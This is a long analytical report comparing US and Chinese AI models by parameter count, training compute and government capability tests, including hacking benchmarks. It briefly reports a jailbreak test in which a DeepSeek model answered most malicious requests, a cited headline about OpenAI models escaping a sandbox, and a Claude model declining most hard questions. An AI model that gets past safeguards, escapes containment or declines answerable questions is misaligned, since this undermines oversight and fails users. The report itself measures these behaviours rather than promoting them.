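The strongest correlations come from samples with an enormous range of sizes. The largest model in the particle-physics study has 2,500 times as many parameters as the smallest, and in Li's sample the ratio is about 12,000. It's hardly surprising that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters beats one with a few hundred million. The leading models of rival countries are much closer together. If one is four times the size of the other, Li's curve predicts a difference of about 10 points on obscure facts. Letting DeepSeek V4-Pro reason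 before answering raised its score on the same test by 17 points, and its size stayed the same. (That was the largest gain in Li's sample; the average over 30 models was about 2 points.)

Other differences between the models also get mixed up with size:

- **Release date.** Newer models tend to be larger, and they also benefit from newer training methods.
- **Budget.** A developer that can afford to train 2.8 trillion parameters can probably also afford better data, more experiments and longer post-training.
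- **Reasoning effort.** In the Japanese study, every model with an adjustable setting scored higher at maximum effort than at minimum effort.

Trott and colleagues controlled for some of this by including training tokens and instruction tuning in their regression, and their study is the best evidence here that size itself matters. But their largest models had about 32 billion parameters, roughly a ninetieth of Kimi K3's total. None of the studies controlled for budget. Size may still help analysts of national strength as a sign of a large budget, even where the parameters themselves add little.

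### How large the main current models are

The table gives the four largest Chinese flagship families as listed in Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?*, along with three related models. The scores are from the Japanese exams, taken without tools. Sugiura and colleagues tested the smaller "Flash" versions of the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models, so three of the flagships have no score.

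| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Japanese finance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 83.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 79.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 4.0% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | Not tested |
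| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 59.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 753 billion | 40 billion | 5.3% | Not tested |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | 320 billion | 18 billion | 5.6% | 57.7 |

All of these models use fewer parameters per token than GPT-3 did in 2020. Total parameter counts also exaggerate some differences between them. DeepSeek V4-Pro has more than twice as many parameters as GLM-5.3 but uses only about a fifth more per token. Kimi K2.6 has three times as many parameters as GLM-5.3-Flash and scored 1.4 points higher.

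Even an open-weight model's parameter count isn't completely fixed. According to Turing Post, people quote 743, 744 and 753 billion parameters for the same copy of GLM-5.3, depending on whether they count certain components, such as the tables that convert between text and numbers. The difference is just over 1 per cent, far smaller than the uncertainty about closed models.

### Large models that disappointed

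In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model with nearly 2 trillion total parameters and 288 billion active ones. It was still in training, but Meta said it already beat GPT-4.5 and the leading models from Anthropic and Google on several mathematics and science tests. The following month the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta never released it, so nobody outside the company could check the scores.

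Behemoth would have put Meta well ahead of DeepSeek by parameter count, since DeepSeek's V3 had 671 billion parameters. Meta did get some use from Behemoth as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 Maverick. But the smaller Llama 4 models also did poorly for their size on tests of memory. On Li's test, Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, gave as many correct answers as a typical model with 18 billion. Li thinks Scout may have declined to answer many questions.

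The United Arab Emirates had a similar experience. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government laboratory in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. It had about 2.5 times as many parameters as Meta's Llama 2 70B and took about four times as much compute to train. On the public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, the two models scored almost the same. The institute then turned to smaller models, and the Falcon 3 models it released in December 2024 had at most 10 billion parameters.

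Mistral Large 4 is a European example, although it comes from a private company. It was the only open-weight model from outside China in the Japanese study. It ranked seventh of the nine without tools, and with tools only Kimi K2.6 did worse. Japanese finance is a narrow subject that Mistral may never have prioritized, so the result is better evidence that size is a weak guide to capability than it is of how good Mistral's models are in general.

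### The densing law

Comparing sizes is especially misleading when the models come from different years. A model's capability density is the size a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's actual size. A model with 14 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 28 billion has a density of 2. The "densing law" is the observed trend that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.5 months. At that rate, it rises about elevenfold in a year, so a model with 10 billion parameters would match one from a year earlier with about 110 billion.

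Stanford University's AI Index reports that the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU in 2022 was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed the same mark with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction in two years. The parameter count therefore halved every 3.4 months, which agrees closely with the law.

Measuring from PaLM overstates the reduction, however, because DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU in March 2022 with only 70 billion parameters. From Chinchilla to Phi-3-mini, the parameter count fell about 18-fold, or by half every six months. PaLM was also badly undertrained by the Chinchilla rule, with about 1.4 training tokens per parameter, while Phi-3-mini had nearly 900. Much of the fall from 540 billion to 3.8 billion parameters therefore came from a one-time shift in developers' compute from size to data.

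The law also doesn't apply to everything a model can do. Li tested whether newer models answered questions about obscure facts better than older ones of the same size, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the law held for facts, scores should have risen by about 1.3 points a month, but they rose by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have become much better at teaching small models to reason but apparently no better at fitting facts into them.

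The GPQA figure relies on developers' own scores, and some of the rise may come from training on similar questions. The rise is still large enough to matter in a comparison between countries. If a Chinese model came out six months after an American model of the same size, the trend alone would put the Chinese model about 12 points ahead.

### Estimating the size of closed models

These correlations exclude most of the leading American models because their developers don't publish parameter counts. Researchers estimate the counts in three main ways.

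Serving speed and price can indicate a model's size, because a larger model needs more computation per token and is therefore slower and more expensive to run. In 2024 Erdil used this relationship to estimate the size of GPT-4o, which generated 100 to 150 tokens a second. Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply scaled-down versions of GPT-4 would run on NVIDIA's H200 chips, assuming each chip costs $3 an hour. A model about an eighth the size of GPT-4 best matched GPT-4o's speed and price, giving an estimate of around 200 billion parameters.

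Estimating a model's size from its price depends on the provider's profit margin, which outsiders don't know, and on GPT-4's size, which is itself an estimate. Prices can also differ between models of the same size. For example, Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3 and $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone judging by price would wrongly conclude that K3.1 Pro is smaller.

Li estimates a model's size from a curve that links size to knowledge of obscure facts. To measure the error, Li removed each of the 93 open-weight models in turn, refitted the curve and predicted the size of the missing one. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, and 86 per cent were within a factor of three. The worst prediction was about 490 billion parameters for NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B, seven times its actual size. The curve is least reliable for the largest models, where accuracy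 matters most, because only two of the models used to fit it had a trillion parameters or more.

A model that refuses to answer also looks smaller than it is. On one set of difficult questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15 per cent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85 per cent. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower, which on Li's curve would make it more than 20 times smaller, although the two models probably know about the same amount.

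Nikolić estimates a model's size from how accurately it predicts the next word in famous texts, using a curve fitted to 19 dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić refitted the curve with one model left out at a time, every prediction for the omitted model was within a factor of two of its true size. For mixture-of-experts models, the method gives only a minimum. In a check on 16 such models, the minimum was never too high, but it ranged from 11 to 86 per cent of the true size. Two of the 16 have a trillion parameters each, and the curve put one at 667 billion and the other at 198 billion. The method excludes any model whose reasoning can't be turned off, such as OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro.

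All three methods can be applied to GPT-4o:

| Method | Error on models of known size | Estimate for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and price (Erdil) | Not tested this way; factor of 2 by Erdil's own judgement | about 200 billion |
| Obscure facts (Li) | Typically a factor of 1.5; 90% range a factor of 3.2 | about 400 billion, from its score of 65.4% |
| Famous texts (Nikolić) | Within a factor of 2 for dense models; often far too low for mixture-of-experts models | about 140 billion, with a minimum of 111 billion |

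The estimates are compatible, given their errors, but the highest is nearly three times the lowest, a wider gap than that between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The uncertainty is greater for newer models. Li estimates that Claude Fable 5 has 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so Fable 5 could be less than half its size or four times as large, and nobody outside Anthropic knows which. Fable 5 scored 16 points higher than Kimi K3 on the Japanese exams. If Fable 5 is four times as large, its size may account for much of that lead. If it is smaller, Anthropic must have better data or methods, which would be more worrying for a Chinese competitor and more encouraging for an American official.

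Li's estimates can't show how well size predicts capability, because they are based on scores on a knowledge test. Any model that knows a lot will get a large estimate, so a correlation between estimated size and knowledge is partly a product of the method. Estimates based on price have a similar problem, since a company can charge more for a better model whatever its size.

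## Is training compute a better indicator than size?

Analysts who can't find out how large a rival's models are, or who distrust parameter counts, often compare training compute instead. Compute is in some ways a better indicator because it depends on both a model's size and the amount of text it trained on, so a developer can't inflate it by adding parameters and then barely training them. Ranked by compute, Alibaba's 10-trillion-parameter M6-10T falls far below GPT-3, as it should. Compute also requires specialised chips, which have to be made, shipped and powered. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that regulators relied on compute because it is scarce and trackable, but also because they assumed that more pretraining was the way to more capable AI. That assumption has held up less well than the first reason.

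### Two ways to estimate a training run

One method is the compute rule, at six operations per active parameter per token. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Large runs often reach only 30 to 40 per cent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

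DeepSeek published enough about V3 to try both methods. Its technical report gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens, and 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 chips, or about 54 days.

- **From the model:** 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.
- **From the chips:** 2.664 million hours is 9.6 billion chip-seconds. An H800 can do at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the chips could have done 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed. At 30 per cent utilisation they would have done 2.8 × 10²⁴, and at 40 per cent 3.8 × 10²⁴.

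The two methods agree if the chips ran at about 35 per cent of their peak speed, which is plausible. The comparison also tests whether DeepSeek reported its chip-hours honestly. If it had reported a fifth as many for the same model and text, the chips would have had to run at over 170 per cent of their peak speed, which is impossible.

The hardware method can overestimate training compute, however. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Anyone who started from the 8-bit peak and still assumed 35 per cent utilisation would get 6.6 × 10²⁴ operations, double the right answer.

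For closed models, outsiders usually know neither the tokens nor the chip-hours, so they have to guess several of these quantities at once.

### How compute thresholds entered the law

Regulators need to decide which models to examine before anyone has tested them. Compute was a convenient basis for a threshold because developers plan it before training starts.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in December 2026 |
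|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties apply from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10²⁶ | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US export rule of January 2025 | 10²⁶ | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶, plus a cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |

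Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on other criteria. The first criterion the Act lists is the number of parameters.

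President Biden's 2023 order required American developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The export rule would have restricted sending the parameters of closed models above that threshold abroad. No federal law has replaced either. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, that were still proposals in late November.

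KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he argued could give people "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10²⁶ compute threshold. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents and places the heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million. A California State Assembly analysis shows that legislators narrowed the bill before it passed by excluding models below the threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. Changing the threshold therefore requires a new law.

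New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November, California's government published recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Those standards would cover developers whose models are trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

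Compute thresholds can miss capable models such as DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. R1, which alarmed the American industry a month later, added only about 5 per cent to V3's chip-hours.

### What a fixed threshold means after two years

The same amount of training compute produces a more capable model each year, because developers keep finding better architectures, cleaner data and better training methods. Researchers measure this algorithmic progress as the fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. A fixed compute threshold therefore makes little sense, because the capability it corresponds to rises each year.

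Early estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency come from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. For language models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year.

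Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at a faster rate. Individual benchmarks go out of date too quickly to show a long trend, so they first combined 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from more compute and b reflects the quality of the methods. Finding k is the hard part, because developers usually improve their methods and increase their compute at the same time. Ho and colleagues therefore looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the recipe stays the same and only the scale changes. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points to a model's capability (0.168 × ln 10). That is roughly the gap between the original GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5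 Sonnet.

Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain. The three Llama families give rates of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 family, which produced the 20, but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

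The table shows what these rates would do to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7× (image recognition) | 5.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.3 years |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 years |
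| 9× | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 years |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take slightly less compute than DeepSeek-V3 in two years. A developer with DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could then reach it in about six or seven weeks. Falling compute requirements also weaken the legal thresholds. Even if they fall only threefold a year, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations in December 2026 would be about as capable as one that would have taken 3 × 10²⁷ operations with the methods of October 2023, when Biden signed the order.

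These calculations probably overstate how much small developers gain from better methods. Ho and colleagues assumed that methods improve equally at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help large runs more than small ones. In an example with made-up numbers, a mixture-of-experts design saves almost no compute in a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. If real methods behave like this, a country with few chips can't get the full efficiency gain just by waiting for frontier methods to leak out.

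Compute is also getting cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that operations per dollar increase about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with a sixfold yearly algorithmic gain, the cost of reaching a fixed capability would fall about eightfold a year. Compute monitoring would have to cover smaller and smaller clusters to catch equally capable models.

### Kaplan's disclosure about Claude

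In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law study, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's compute had typically been too high.

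According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes post-training. If so, most of the year's Claude models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, even though Claude is one of the two or three best model families in the world. The strongest ones may still exceed the threshold. In a reply to the post, Vladimir_Nesov wrote that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos had probably used more compute.

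Nesov's reply also shows how an outside estimate goes wrong. Nesov had put the first Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, based partly on what it should cost to serve them. After the disclosure, Nesov changed the assumed number format from 8-bit to 16-bit, lowered the assumed utilisation, and halved the assumed training tokens per active parameter from 120 to 60. Nesov then guessed about half as much hardware, and 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion. The original assumptions were each reasonable, but together they made the estimate several times too high.

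Such errors also distort comparisons between countries. Suppose an analyst believes that an American model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and an equally capable Chinese model took 10²⁶. The Chinese developer's methods would appear three times as efficient. If the American model really took 10²⁶, that advantage disappears.

The disclosure also worried backslashN because proposals for international agreements on AI often depend on spotting large training runs, and a run below 10²⁶ operations is easier to hide. At V3's efficiency, 10,000 H800 chips would need about 11 months to perform 10²⁶ operations but only about five weeks to perform 10²⁵. Nesov was less alarmed. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods are about three times as efficient, matching it still takes about 10²⁶. Both figures are guesses, since Anthropic hasn't published figures for individual models.

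### The $5.6 million dispute

Even an accurate figure for a training run leaves out much of what went into the model. The best-known argument about this is over V3's price.

DeepSeek's report gives a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer passages took 119,000 of these, post-training took 5,000, and pretraining took the rest. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. The report states that this figure covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and experiments.

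Few people read that far, and after R1 came out in January 2025, the figure circulated as the price of matching American AI. On 27 January, NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion in market value, partly because investors wondered whether developers would still need so many chips.

The objections came quickly. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, about 90 times the famous figure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 was about where the normal fall in costs would put it. (Amodei was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek.)

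DeepSeek's defenders fairly point out that the company never presented $5.6 million as its total budget, and the figure is consistent with the arithmetic above. The $500 million isn't V3's cost either, because the same chips also served other models, experiments and users, and DeepSeek still had them afterwards. The $5.6 million is a good estimate of the cost of repeating V3's final run with the recipe already in hand, but a poor guide to the cost of finding that recipe.

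The gap consists of several things that a single run's compute leaves out:

- **Experiments and failed runs.** Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only a minority went on the final training runs of models it released.
- **Synthetic data.** Generating training text with another model takes compute that appears in nobody's total for the new model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their analysis for this reason. The AI Act's recitals do count synthetic data towards the 10²⁵, but a regulator would have to know about it.
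- **Post-training.** V3's original post-training was 0.2 per cent of its chip-hours, and the small amount that R1 added was worth about a year of progress.

Kaplan published a similar case from Anthropic's models, summarised in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137 to o3's 149. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their losses can't be compared with each other, but each comparison here is between models from the same company.

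### Capability or capacity?

Training compute tracks capability among models trained in the same way, as the Llama families show. It also usually distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones when their compute differs by orders of magnitude. Nobody has built a leading general-purpose model with little compute.

A threefold difference in training compute doesn't reliably show which of two models is better. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 points of each other, and with k at 0.168, a threefold difference in compute is worth about as much. Larger gaps in compute can mislead too. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, over 11 times as many as V3. Five months later, V3 about equalled it on MMLU (88.5 per cent against 88.6) and beat it on GPQA Diamond (59.1 against 51.1) and AIME 2024 (39.2 against 23.3). Sixfold yearly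 progress would explain a factor of only about two over five months. DeepSeek must have been several times more efficient than Meta for other reasons, such as its mixture-of-experts design, and a ranking by compute would have hidden this advantage.

A training run is somewhat better evidence of a developer's capacity than parameter count, but it only establishes a minimum. DeepSeek's run proves that the company had at least 2,048 H800s and engineers who could keep them running for two months, but not how many other chips it had.

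Total compute is more informative about capacity. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. At V3's cost per operation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $160 million, less than 2 per cent of that quarter's spending. A company with this much compute can run many experiments at once, which is how it finds the algorithmic gains that make each run cheaper. This is why Kaplan, who argues that compute is a poor guide to any one model, still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

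The counterargument is that more spending on compute doesn't necessarily mean more research. Much of Anthropic's compute goes to serving customers, and a company with a popular product may have less left for new models than its spending suggests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, which would help settle the question for companies that agree.

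## What do direct tests of foreign models show, and how far can they be trusted?

Parameter counts and training compute describe how a developer made a model, so an analyst still has to guess what the model can do. Giving rival models the same tasks and comparing the results is more direct. This is fairly easy with Chinese models because most of the leading ones are open-weight.

The US government tests foreign models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI from the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. NIST recently started calling it CAISSI, but the results below all appeared under the older name.

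### How CAISI turns test results into one score

Suppose one model solves 80 per cent of an easy test and another solves 60 per cent of a hard one. The percentages alone don't show which model is better. Exam designers have the same problem when students sit different papers. Their solution is item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. CAISI (2026) treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. The chance that a model solves a task is:

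p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. If ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, the model succeeds 73 per cent of the time, and if it does so by two units, 88 per cent.

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, since neither is known beforehand. It uses the results of 35 models on tasks from 16 benchmarks, and a program searches for the values that make those successes and failures most likely. A task counts as hard if only the strongest models solve it, and a model counts as able if it solves hard tasks. CAISI gives equal weight to five areas (hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within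 an area.

CAISI then converts the abilities to a points scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 and a 90 per cent chance is odds of 9.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds on any task are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high. The effect on the success rate depends on how hard the task is:

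| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18.

The raw scores show a smaller gap. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, V4 Pro solved 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 solved 79 per cent, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of success only about 4.4 times as high. This is partly because benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. If V4 Pro had a 90 per cent chance on half the tasks in a test and a 2 per cent chance on the other half, GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds on every task, would have chances of 99 and 22 per cent. Their average scores would be 46 and 61 per cent, and the odds calculated from those averages would differ by a factor of only 1.8.

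The other reason is that the formula gives each model a single level of ability, while models are better at some tasks than others. V4 Pro was about as good as GPT-5.5 at competition mathematics but far behind at hacking. The 93 per cent figure is therefore a rough average over many kinds of task.

### What the tests found

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests,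 compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed in December 2025. It found K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. The model narrowly beat GPT-5 on a set of mathematics problems (93.1 per cent against 91.8) but solved far fewer of the hacking challenges in Cybench (40.0 against 73.5). CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics, but this description fits its own results poorly. K2 Thinking gained nothing on Cybench, but it gained 14 points on the other hacking test and about 7 on each mathematics test, more than on any test of software or science.

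In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed about as well as GPT-5, from August 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, it had performed on a level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking, so it lagged by about six months overall and four in hacking. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test in which models rewrite a program in a different programming language.

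CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 only on hacking and published the results a week after the model's release, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser and scores how far it gets towards taking control. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports the American average on ExploitBench.

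| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete break-ins | 1 of 10 | – | 6 and 7 of 10 (the best two) |

The ExploitBench gap is too large to be luck. The number of complete break-ins is much less certain, because one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1 to about 45 per cent. Kimi K3's overall hacking score also has a wider margin of error than other models' scores, because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

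The newest Chinese model that CAISI has assessed is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In September CAISI found it to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Testers outside the US government also found it strong. In tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested it, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that its ability to write attack code is more than twice its predecessor's.

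### What a gap of 2.7 per cent means

Many people sum up the AI race between America and China in a single percentage, which can be small enough to sound like a tie. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3 per cent and called it the lowest on record.

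The Stanford figure comes from ratings on Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the same arithmetic as CAISI's scale, except that each model is rated against other models instead of tasks. The American lead was 39 points, which means voters would be expected to prefer the American model in about 56 of every 100 contests (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56).

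The 2.7 per cent figure comes from dividing the 39-point lead by a rating of about 1,450. But only differences between ratings mean anything, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model's rating, its predicted votes would stay the same, but the lead would become almost 9 per cent. Likewise, GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro on CAISI's scale is 58 per cent of V4 Pro's 800 points, but would be 26 per cent if CAISI added 1,000 points to every score.

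The 56 per cent is meaningful, but it measures voters' preferences. Many requests on such a site are easy enough for both models to answer well, and voters usually can't tell whether a long proof or security software is correct. Two models can therefore get similar Arena scores even when one is much better at hard tasks.

Two days after Kimi K3's release, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. It reported that Kimi K3 had passed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Five days later, the British and American institutes published the hacking scores above. Both results can be right, since a model can be excellent at building web pages and poor at breaking into browsers, but neither measures a country's overall position.

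Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines scores from several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index instead of using votes. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the model passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on that index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Its standing could have fallen without the model getting worse, because a place on the index depends on which rival models are included that day and which tests the company counts. Anyone who quotes a ranking should give its date and the version of the index.

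### How scores become months

A lag in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, and unlike a percentage, it doesn't depend on where the scale starts. But there are several ways to calculate it, and they can give very different results.

Suppose the best American model scores 800 in January, a new one scores 1,000 in July, and a Chinese model scores 900 in December. The July model was the first American one to reach 900, so the lag is five months. A trend line through the two American scores passes 900 in April, which makes the lag eight months. CAISI draws trend lines but also names the American model with the most similar score, and these two methods can give different results.

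Random error in the scores matters much less than the choice of tests, which accounts for most of the difference between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's of eight. The American frontier rose from roughly V4 Pro's level in August 2025 to 1260 by late April 2026, nearly 60 points a month, so a 28-point margin of error amounts to only about two weeks of progress.

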